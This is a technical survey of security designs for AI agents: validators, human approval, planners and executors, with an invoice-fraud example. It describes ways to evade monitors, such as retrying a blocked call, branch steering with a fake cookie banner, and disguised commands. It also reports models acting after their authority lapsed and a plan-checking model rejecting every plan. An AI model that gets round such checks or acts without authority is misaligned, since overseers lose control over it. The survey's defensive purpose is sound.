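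The system is meant for procedures in which order matters. Under the telecom policy, an agent handling an unpaid bill must confirm that it is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept, take the payment and check that the bill now counts as paid. A validator that examines only the payment cannot prevent a mistake in the earlier steps. More than half of the telecom requirements depend on order, but very few of the airline and retail ones do.

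PolicyGuide works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a model turns the written policy into a graph of steps, and people check the graph against the policy.
2. Whenever the customer writes, a verifier model finds the place of each open request in the graph.
3. It moves each request forward past the steps whose conditions hold. A fact counts only if a tool result confirms it, and consent counts only if the customer gave it.
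4. At the first unmet step it stops and tells the agent what to do next.
5. A tool that changes data becomes available only when the request reaches the step that authorises it.

Kang and colleagues also prove that a verifier that never errs and whose refusals are binding guarantees compliance with the procedure if and only if it examines every possible first wrong move before that move takes effect. The version they tested doesn't meet these conditions. It removes the first unauthorised change after each customer message and sends a correction, but then blocks nothing more until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call will succeed. If the verifier crashes, the agent carries on without it.

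The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts, with simulated customers.

| Policy | No validator | Model checks each change | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The large gain is in telecom, where order matters most. The differences in retail could be due to chance, as could PolicyGuide's lead over the simpler model check on the airline tasks. Kang and colleagues also tested a fixed-code validator on the airline tasks, and it reached 52%. PolicyGuide scored 10 points higher, but that could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model or code makes the better validator. PolicyGuide also adds 34 to 56 cents to the cost of each conversation and makes it take more than five times as long.

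The validators in Claude Code and Codex can veto actions, and both products limit repeated attempts. Claude Code hands the session to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in total, while Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. This is close to a bound approval, except that the validator reviews the retry and can deny it again.

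### When the validator is unsure

Anthropic uses a two-stage check to handle doubtful cases. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real overeager actions.

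In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. This is a serious weakness because judging consent is the main reason for using a model validator. Anthropic tried to fix it by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

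### Error rates in use

Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company showed 1,053 paid testers a dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This was probably an easier test for the classifier than the 52 overeager actions, because these commands were clearly dangerous, while the danger of the overeager actions depended on how far the user's permission went.

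Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with invented cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. This fits the earlier finding by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues that a critic with no new facts adds little. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher miss rate, 81%, in an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because some risky changes were file edits that skip the classifier.

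*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits the harm it can do, and the reviewer judges only requests to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three.

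On invented test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks in three serious categories, and 90.2% across all categories. Some of the additional misses were attacks that the researchers did not consider serious.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, often out of habit. If Codex users do the same, the reviewer's agreement with them is better evidence that it is convenient than that it is safe. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the reviewer can even approve a high-risk action if it judges that the user has given enough authorisation.

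Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. None of the injected attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. However, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's validator works. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03% of the time, which suggests that OpenAI's reviewer and sandbox together stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

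Neither company recommends relying on its validator alone where the stakes are high. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. The measurements also come from coding agents, and misreading consent may be more or less common with payments or job applications.

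### Rules first, a model last

A designer can also combine the two kinds of validator. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, arranges the checks in tiers, with the most predictable first:

1. **Fixed rules** deny an action, allow it or send it on, depending on its type and target.
2. **A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier** look for signs of attack, such as disguised commands. Either can block the action. If the classifier is suspicious but not confident, it passes the action to the next tier.
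3. **A language model**, different from the agent's, judges the actions that reach it, up to 100 a day by default.
4. **A person** decides what the model cannot. If nobody answers within five minutes, the verdict is deny.

An error at any tier also leads to denial. To detect hijacking, the system gives the model a secret string to repeat in its answer and blocks the action if the string is missing. The model's check takes about two seconds. The planner runs in a separate process with no access to tools, but the validator and the executor share a process, as in *PlanTwin*.

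Fokou tested the system on 280 attacks and 50 legitimate actions. By default it blocked 277 of the attacks, or 98.9%, and none of the legitimate actions. With so few legitimate cases, the true rate of false denials could be as high as about 6%. The default settings exempt seven types of action, including sending email and deleting files, from the classifier because it raised too many false alarms on them. When the classifier checked every action, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions.

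The language model misjudged all three attacks that got through by default. One was a web request to a plausible-looking address. Fokou argues that the system remains safe on the first two tiers alone, which matters because an attacker could use up the model's daily budget with dubious requests. But the model decided 73 of the test attacks, so this claim needs to be tested separately.

The results also call for caution because Fokou, an independent researcher, tested his own implementation. After the first tests exposed gaps, he closed them with new rules and 17 new patterns. The published figures came after those changes, so they are not from a clean test on unseen attacks. His breakdown of blocked attacks by tier also adds up to 280, three more than the system blocked.

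Fokou injected the tool calls directly, with no agent involved, because the three models he tried earlier had refused every harmful request. This is a reasonable way to test a validator if we assume an attacker fully controls the planner. It doesn't show whether a working agent could still finish its tasks with the validator in place, or whether an attacker could learn from each denial how to get past it.

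Invoice 7802 would probably get through Parallax. The language model receives only the proposed action and its contents, which makes it harder to manipulate but means it would not receive the clerk's complaint about the missing parts. The payment might not reach the model at all, because an "allow" from the fixed rules is final. To catch it, a company would have to send the model both the clerk's messages and the payments that the rules allow. If the strictest verdict still applied, an attacker who fooled the model would gain nothing beyond what the rules already allowed. However, the model would wrongly block a payment each time it misinterpreted messages from a clerk who did want to pay.

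## The case for a human validator

A finance manager who received invoice 7802 for approval could ask the clerk what "deal with" meant, or might remember that the supplier had sent short deliveries before. Rules and models can use only what somebody has recorded or typed, but a person can find out the rest. A person is also accountable, because the company can ask the manager to justify a payment and can discipline one who approves payments without reading them.

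*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly argues that because prompts are imprecise and some ambiguity about what users want always remains, a language model should help people decide but should not make the final decision. The paper cites a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy. That is good enough for drafting a policy that the user then edits, but a validator with that accuracy would decide differently from the user about one time in seven.

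### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as it stood in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
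- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. Its closest requirement to this is for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. According to the text reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

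The AI Act's duty on automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have too many requests to check each one carefully.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights, which may include letting them ask for a human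 to intervene.

An employer can therefore stay outside Article 22 by having a person decide which applicants to reject, but the person has to make a real decision. The UK has replaced Article 22 with new provisions, *Automated processing and significant decisions*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Clicking "approve" on every rejection without reading it would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

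Neither law would normally apply to invoice 7731, because paying for machine parts is not a high-risk use and the supplier is a company. The buyer chooses to require the manager's approval, so the case for it depends on how well people review.

### When to ask and what to show

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which actions a person reviews. "Deny" rules block the most dangerous actions, "allow" rules let low-risk ones through, and everything else goes to a human. Designers sort actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Cedar, by contrast, denies any action that no rule covers. Sending those actions to a person avoids some false denials, but every gap in the policy then adds to the reviewer's work.

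*Beyond the Black Box* (Thatikonda, 2026) proposes a points system for the same purpose. Sensitive data, powerful operations and transfers of $10,000 or more add points, and the total determines whether the action runs automatically or goes to a colleague, the security team or the compliance team. Such a scheme is easy to get wrong. The article's sample code has no weight for deletion, so deleting internal records scores 10 points and runs automatically, while editing them scores 25 and goes to a colleague.

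A label such as "approve deployment" is too vague for the reviewer. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend showing the action's targets, values, timing and preconditions. The manager reviewing invoice 7731 should also see which rule triggered the review.

The approval can still go wrong if the facts change afterwards, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls stale consent. The manager in the invoice case approved a payment "to the account on file". If the executor looks up that account only when it pays, somebody could change the supplier's record after the approval and divert the money without changing the wording of the approved action. A bound approval should therefore contain the account number itself. *Guarded Commits* (2026) goes further and ties the approval to the evidence the person reviewed, the version of the policy and the path the action takes to execution.

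If nobody answers an approval request, the system should refuse the action. If silence counted as consent, an attacker could send the request at night or bury it among hundreds of others, and the action would go ahead without anyone approving it. Parallax waits five minutes before denying a request, which may suit a coding session. A supplier's invoice could reasonably wait a day, though a late approval requires checking the facts again.

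### Who writes the summary

Many coding agents write the description that the user sees before approving an action. A hijacked agent can describe a dangerous command as harmless, or pad the text until the dangerous part scrolls out of view. The security firm Checkmarx named this attack Lies-in-the-Loop. In an example from *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026), the agent writes "Apply the recommended editor settings" above a disguised command that downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it.

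Weng calls the missing protection consent integrity and defines it by four conditions:

1. Trusted software outside the agent writes the description, working from the real action and ignoring the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether the action destroys something.
3. The agent can neither alter what appears on the screen nor answer the prompt itself.
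4. Only the action that the person approved can run.

The idea comes from digital signatures and hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, where a trusted display shows the details of a transaction. Commands are harder to display than transactions because attackers can disguise them and no software can explain all of them. Weng therefore relaxes the second condition, requiring the software to report what it can establish and mark everything else "uninspectable", so that it never presents an action as safe merely because it could not interpret it.

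Weng's prototype writes the descriptions and ties each approval to one action, but it relies on the agent being unable to bypass it or tamper with the screen. On 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, it flagged 90% and let 10% through without requesting approval. All the cases it let through used programs on its trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal commands, it marked 87% as uninspectable, mostly because the program was not on the list. Lengthening the list would reduce interruptions but let more abuse go undetected.

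Structured actions should ease this problem, since they need no decoding. But Weng's experiments involved no human reviewers, and an accurate description helps only if the reviewer reads and understands it.

### How well people review

An accurate description of one action may also leave out what makes the action wrong. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to the company's auditor. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the tool is permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

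*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
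| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fourth screen states the combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It links that statement to the logged events behind it. Most of the improvement came earlier, from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the fourth screen.

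Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The volunteers were unpaid and may have been less careful than a finance manager. But half of their requests were unsafe, which gave them a strong reason to stay alert, whereas a manager might see one fraudulent payment in a thousand.

People who rarely see a bad request get used to approving, which is called approval fatigue. The blog tianpan.co (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's more recent figure is 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic's test with a single planted command is better evidence, because testers let the command through 86.4% of the time. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen. The tasks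 and people differed too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is consistent with reviewers paying less attention when danger is rare.

### Cases that never reach a reviewer

A careful reviewer can't help if the system fails to escalate the case. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026, *Algorithms*) measured this risk in setting up accounts for new employees. A model assigned each employee to one of three levels: standard, enhanced or human approval. Company policy required human approval for managers and contractors with access to highly sensitive data, which applied to 43 of the 166 employee profiles. The profiles were synthetic, but a contact-centre company had checked them for realism.

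On its own, the model Qwen2.5 escalated none of the 43 profiles that needed a person's approval. It rated all of them "enhanced", one level too low. Its overall accuracy was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles did not need approval. Another model, Llama 3.1, escalated all 43 but also sent 10 employees' profiles to a reviewer unnecessarily.

The researchers then added a fixed rule, which they call a floor:

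final level = max(level the model proposes, minimum level the policy requires)

Here "max" means the stricter of the two. Ordinary code computes the policy's minimum from the employee's recorded access, seniority and type of employment. With this minimum in place, all 43 cases went to a person under both models, and the sensitive tasks stayed blocked until that person approved them. The rule never lowers a level, so eight unnecessary reviews remained with Llama 3.1.

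Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that the floor's perfect score follows from the formula. The real finding is the failure without the floor, but its scope is narrow. The prompt did not include the company's policy, so Qwen2.5 lacked the company's criteria for escalation. Both models were also small and old by current standards. The study shows the danger of leaving escalation to a model's general assessment of risk, but a current model given the written rule might do much better.

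The mistake would be hard to notice. The new manager gets an account, everything works, and nobody receives a request they could have refused. Pacella and colleagues warn that a missed escalation may stay hidden until an audit or an incident.

### Asking less often and testing the reviewers

One response to these findings is to narrow what people review. The company would use fixed rules to decide which cases need a person, show reviewers only high-impact actions, and regularly plant errors to measure how many they catch.

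Fixed routing has the best support because of the floor, but the floor works only if the policy and the recorded facts are right. Code would apply a policy with Thatikonda's missing weight for deletions just as strictly as a correct policy.

Asking human validators for approval less often plausibly helps, but this is largely untested. Thatikonda argues that reviewing everything leads to habitual approval, but offers no measurements. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls fewer requests a practical direction, but leaves open where to set the threshold. Hossain and colleagues gave every volunteer the same number of requests and the same share of unsafe ones, so their study did not test the effect of asking less often. They recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

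A threshold based on impact can also exclude the cases where a person could help most. Invoice 7802, for example, was too small to reach the manager, who could have asked the clerk about it. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person the cases where the monitoring software lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing. In their own tests the software blocked those cases instead, so this idea also needs testing.

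Planted errors can clearly measure how much reviewers miss, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command and Hossain and colleagues did with unsafe requests. Neither experiment tested whether planting errors regularly would keep reviewers alert over months of real work. A company that tried this would have to make sure that the executor refuses a planted payment even after a manager approves it. It would also need many planted payments. If a manager catches all of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and it takes about 60 without a miss to lower that limit to 5%.

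## How much freedom the executor should have

A validator can approve only what a proposal contains. If the executor still has to work out how to carry out an approved step, it makes part of the decision without review.

### Four designs and an outage

Suppose an agent is paying invoice 7731 to the supplier's correct account, and the purchase-order system goes down just before the agent needs to read the order. The table lists four designs, from least to most freedom for the executor.

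| Design | Who chooses the next action during the run | What happens in the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, no planner | Nobody; developers wrote the same steps for every invoice | The software follows the developers' fallback, such as retrying for an hour and then alerting a clerk |
| Frozen plan, run by ordinary code | Nobody; the planner wrote the steps for this request | The code follows the planner's fallback, or stops if there is none |
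| Frozen plan, steps interpreted by a small model | The small model, within each step | The model looks for the order elsewhere, such as in last night's backup |
| Replanning during execution | The planner, after each result or failure | The planner writes new steps, such as asking the purchasing department to confirm the order |

A fixed workflow suits a company that pays thousands of similar invoices, because people can test the steps before the company pays anything. A language model can still read the documents or sort the requests. The workflow fails when a request doesn't fit its steps, for example when a clerk wants to pay for only the half of a delivery that arrived.

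A frozen plan run by ordinary code could handle that request, since the planner writes new steps each time. This design works best for new tasks that the planner can describe fully in advance, including what to do in an outage.

Letting a small model interpret the steps helps when the obstacles are minor, such as a moved file or a renamed field. The plan only has to name the purchase order, and the model will find it. But the model may instead find a copy attached to a fraudster's email, and that copy would match the invoice perfectly.

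Replanning makes the most sense when the outage continues and there is a deadline, for example if the supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow. The validator still has to check the new plan.

The executor's freedom doesn't change whether the company may pay. The purchase-order rule blocks the payment until the validator can find an open order, so a search by the executor helps only if it finds the order in a source the validator also accepts. If the company already trusts last night's backup, a developer could have written that fallback into the workflow. The argument for more freedom is that nobody can list every useful fallback in advance.

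### Leaving the executor nothing to decide

The measures from the invoice case remove most of the executor's discretion. Actions are structured, their arguments are filled in before approval, only the executor holds the credentials, and each approval is bound to one exact action and works once. The operations should also come from a closed list, so that the executor has no general-purpose command to improvise with.

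Even with these measures, the facts may change between approval and action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it, such as somebody rewriting a script that a user had approved running.

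Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority again at the moment of action. In the invoice case, the executor would pay only if:

- the manager's approval is still in force and covers this payment
- the facts behind the approval still hold, such as the supplier's account details
- any earlier steps it depends on, such as a second signature, are complete
- the payment request matches the approved one exactly
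- nobody has cancelled the task in the meantime

The evidence for all five conditions must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. Somebody updates the record to version 8, and a second manager approves the payment on that basis but then withdraws the approval. A program that checks each condition separately would use the first approval as proof that an approval is in force and the second as proof that version 8 is current. It would pay, although the only approval still in force was based on an outdated record.

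The last check and the action also have to happen as one indivisible operation, or something could change between them. This is hard when approvals and payments are in separate systems. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues an expiring, single-use reservation for the exact action. But a reservation can outlast the approval behind it, so a manager who withdraws consent may be too late to stop the action.

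Capable models may not notice such changes by themselves. Santos-Grueiro told five models to make a change only while its approval and supporting facts still held, then altered the approval or one of the facts partway through the task. When not notified of the alteration, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. They had no way to discover most of the alterations, but in the 14 cases where their tools could have revealed one, they still went ahead in 8 and 9 respectively. When they were notified, the totals fell to one and zero.

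In another version, the models had a tool for checking whether they still had authority. After the change, GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 runs and wrongly went ahead in two, while Sonnet used it in only 12 and wrongly went ahead in 22. Both models obeyed when told of a change, but only GPT-5.6 Sol reliably checked for one, so the check should be in code that runs every time.

### CaMeL: the plan as a program

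CaMeL, which the first section introduced as an example of code-then-execute, leaves the executor almost no discretion but can still use text the planner has never seen. As Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe the system, it works like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
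3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, a second model without tools reads the document and returns the fact in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and access rights, and keeps track of the labels when later steps use the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against that tool's policy and refuses the call if they violate it.

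In the original fraud, the false account number would reach the payment step labelled as coming from the email, so the policy could block it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao apply the same idea to agents without a fixed program by checking where arguments come from.

Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with "comparable task performance". Tallam and Miller put its task completion rate at 67% but give no rate for an unprotected agent, so their figure doesn't show how much CaMeL lowers the rate. They attribute many of the failures to a default policy that rejects any tool call whose arguments depend on untrusted data, even if the call is harmless.

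Tallam and Miller would relax CaMeL's policy for actions that only read data and ask the user to confirm minor changes. They would keep the full check for payments and other irreversible actions and add stronger approval, so users would gain more convenience when managing a calendar than when paying suppliers.

Like AgentCap, CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a fraudster who fools the clerk can get past it. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

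Because the plan is a program, software can examine all of it before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) translates the program into a set of possible states and uses a tool called a model checker to search them for rule violations. The rules can cover the order of events, for example by requiring approval before any payment. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that broke the rule so that the agent can repair the plan. The Dogwood rules discussed earlier also cover sequences, but they act only once the agent is running.

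### ACE: planning without knowing the tools

A planner usually reads descriptions of the available tools, so a malicious tool's description can influence the plan. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by dividing the planning in two. The first planner receives only the user's request and writes an abstract plan using tools it invents. For a request to summarise a file, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser.

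A second planner then turns this into a concrete plan by matching each invented tool to an installed app. It judges each possible match separately, so one app's description cannot steer the planner away from a rival. If several apps would work, the system prefers a combination that needs fewer privileges. Ordinary code also checks where data would go. For example, it rejects a plan that passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal data. During execution, each app runs in its own container, and its output never reaches a language model.

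None of the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark succeeded against ACE. This follows almost directly from the design, because an attack counted as successful only if it triggered the attacker's app, and the executor runs only the apps in the plan. The test did not cover attacks that corrupt the data without changing the plan, which is how the invoice fraud works.

ACE completed 75.2% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks with its best pair of models, and between 47% and 68% when one model did both kinds of planning. A task counted as complete if the right app ran without an error. Most failures occurred because the system didn't find the right app. It found the right one in 82.1% of cases, and 91.7% of those then ran properly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably find the right app more often.

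ACE's ban on models reading app output is harder to fix. ACE could pay an invoice if an installed app extracted the amount and account number as typed values, but it could not let a model read the supplier's email and decide that the invoice needs a different procedure.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking is a hard test for frozen plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to this kind of agent. The planner writes the entire program before any model sees the screen, with branches for what might appear. At each branching point, a separate model describes the screen, another model call checks the description against the planner's prediction, and the interpreter picks the matching branch.

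These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the ones CaMeL needs for AgentDojo. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, and a task counted as done if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the rate was 28%. Five attempts may be acceptable for changing a font, but not for sending a payment, because each attempt could move money.

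Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL with Fides, a related system, in one of the few direct tests of replanning under the same protection. Fides calls the planner again after every step but hides the outside text from it. On a set of 60 tasks, Fides succeeded on 33% of first attempts and CaMeL on 42%. With five attempts, Fides reached 67% and CaMeL 65%. Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. Replanning without seeing the outside text therefore gained little here, perhaps because new information is the main reason to replan.

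Attackers can also target the branches. Most of the plans include a step for closing cookie banners, so Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner and led the agent to another website using only actions in the plan. They call this branch steering. Both of their attacks got past the defences they tried, though one defence stopped some versions of the banner. They expect attacks on specific plans, such as a transfer of funds, to be harder because the attacker has to fool the agent several times in a coordinated way.

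The purchase-order outage carries the same risk, because a branch that accepts a weaker source whenever the main system is down gives a fraudster a reason to cause an outage or fake the error message. The validator should therefore check fallback branches as strictly as the main route.

### Whether executors follow their plans

Ordinary code follows a frozen plan exactly, but a language model executor may not. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested this by giving model-written plans to a general ReAct executor. According to the paper's summary, only 22% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even though extra actions between steps were allowed.

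The full results vary more than this. One model kept the structure in only 12% of runs on a software-repair benchmark. On a fourth benchmark, which used web tasks, the rates were 42% to 68%. Models kept the structure of longer plans less often. In the household game ALFWorld, they kept it for 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

These percentages are rough, because the software that judged the runs agreed only weakly with human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.31 with one reviewer and 0.34 with the other. The two reviewers scored only 0.35 with each other, so people also found it hard to judge whether a run had followed its plan. This is a problem for high-impact actions, because an auditor would have to make the same judgment.

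An executor can be right to leave a plan if the plan is bad. The study also compared executors that followed a fixed plan with executors that revised the remaining steps as they went. Revision did better in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the fixed plan in the other 5. Revision did better with all three models in ALFWorld, where the agent has to search rooms for objects without knowing beforehand where they are. The fixed plan did better with two of the three models on software repair.

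The study's largest improvement, from 0.48 to 0.92 in ALFWorld, came from a method that carries out several complete plans and keeps the best outcome, which is impossible with real payments. With the same model, a method that divides one plan among specialised workers reached 0.84, and a single fixed plan reached 0.56.

Judging a plan by how good it looks may not help much either. When a model scored the ALFWorld plans for quality, its scores barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (0.18 at most). A validator can still usefully check whether a plan breaks a rule, but this result gives little reason to trust its judgment of whether the plan will work.

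### A pilot in which plans did harm

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a result that looks much worse for planning. It tested a small model on questions that take four linked searches to answer, such as naming an explorer's son when the question identifies the explorer only through another person's birthplace. In the agent versions with added checks, 12 of the 15 runs without a plan were correct, compared with 1 of the 12 runs that executed a plan.

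Much of the difference probably comes from how the system divided its steps. The agent had 12, so a plan with four subtasks left three for each, just enough to search, read and answer. One failed search could use up a subtask's share, while an agent without a plan could use its steps wherever it needed them.

Errors also spread from one subtask to the next. In the explorer question, the second subtask returned the wrong person, and the third built on that answer. Each answer passed its own check because it was the right type and appeared in the documents. Afoud and Wu had designed a further check on whether the pieces fit together, but had not yet built it.

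In one version, a model also had to approve each plan before the agent could run it, and it rejected all five. Its usual objection was that the plan did not guarantee a search would find the right person. No plan can guarantee that, so no rewrite could win approval, and the agent went back to working without a plan. A validator for payments could fail the same way if it required proof that every system would be available.

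The pilot is too small to support general conclusions about planning, because it used only five questions and one model with 8 billion parameters. Its 47 runs also included repeats. Afoud and Wu say repeats of the main planned and unplanned versions gave identical results, so the 15 unplanned runs are closer to five independent results than to 15. It is unclear how the planned version could then have produced only one correct answer. Afoud and Wu draw no statistical conclusions. In informal trials with larger models, planning helped an agent that had no checks.

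### Can anyone specify the task beforehand?

The disagreement about how much freedom the executor should have is mostly about whether someone can specify the task before the agent acts. Paying a routine invoice requires the same few facts every time, though their values differ. When a clerk disputes a delivery, the next step depends on what the warehouse, carrier and supplier say. Foerster and colleagues call this data dependency and identify it as the main limit on their system. They also argue that many computer tasks depend less on unexpected findings than they seem to, because a good planner can anticipate most situations.

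Supporters of replanning can point to tasks in which useful instructions arrive partway through. According to *StepGuard* (2026), the AgentDyn benchmark includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks that require changes of plan. This is the benchmark on which agents completed many fewer tasks under Zhang and colleagues' policies. A planner that receives only the user's request cannot allow for a later instruction unless it predicts that one will come.

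Many high-impact tasks could use both approaches. An agent could investigate the disputed delivery with read-only tools, replanning as often as needed, and then propose a single structured action for the validator to check against the company's records. The executor that moves the money would then need no freedom. The investigation might still mislead the agent, and even a search can leak information if the query goes outside the company.

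A fair test would run all four designs on the same real cases. A company could take a few hundred closed invoices, insurance claims or refund requests, including some that involved outages or missing documents, and replay them on a copy of its systems. Before the test, staff who had not seen the outcomes would read each original request and record whether they could list the steps in advance. Each design would use the same models, tools, validator and total budget, without VReAct's fixed share for each subtask.

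The test should count only first attempts and measure how often each design finishes the task, acts without authority, refuses legitimate work or needs a person. It should score whether the agent had authority to act separately from whether it finished the task. Santos-Grueiro found that the standard scoring of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, gave full marks to changes that agents made after losing permission, because it checks only the final state of the database. The cases should also include attackers who know the design and target its fallback branches or replanning.

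The company would have little reason to give its executor any freedom if frozen plans did as well as replanning on the cases staff could specify, and those cases made up nearly all of the work. The extra cost of replanning would be easier to justify if many cases fell outside that group and replanning completed them without more unauthorised actions. We can't tell which is true from the experiments above, because their tasks are mostly household games, web pages, software repairs and quiz questions, where a wrong action doesn't lose money.

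## What the separation stops in tests, and what it costs

Most of the experiments so far tested one part of the design, such as a validator or a frozen plan. Jing tested a planner, a rule-based validator and an executor together. The system sat between an agent and a computer's operating system, and Jing measured how many dangerous operations got through as the protection increased. A fourth role, the auditor, reviews the log on a schedule but plays no part in deciding whether an action runs.

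### Adding protection in layers

Jing fixed 313 test cases before evaluating any version of the system:

- 54 ordinary tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations, such as changing a user's privileges
- 122 dangerous operations in disguise
- 31 attempts to misuse an approval, for example by altering an action after the validator had approved it
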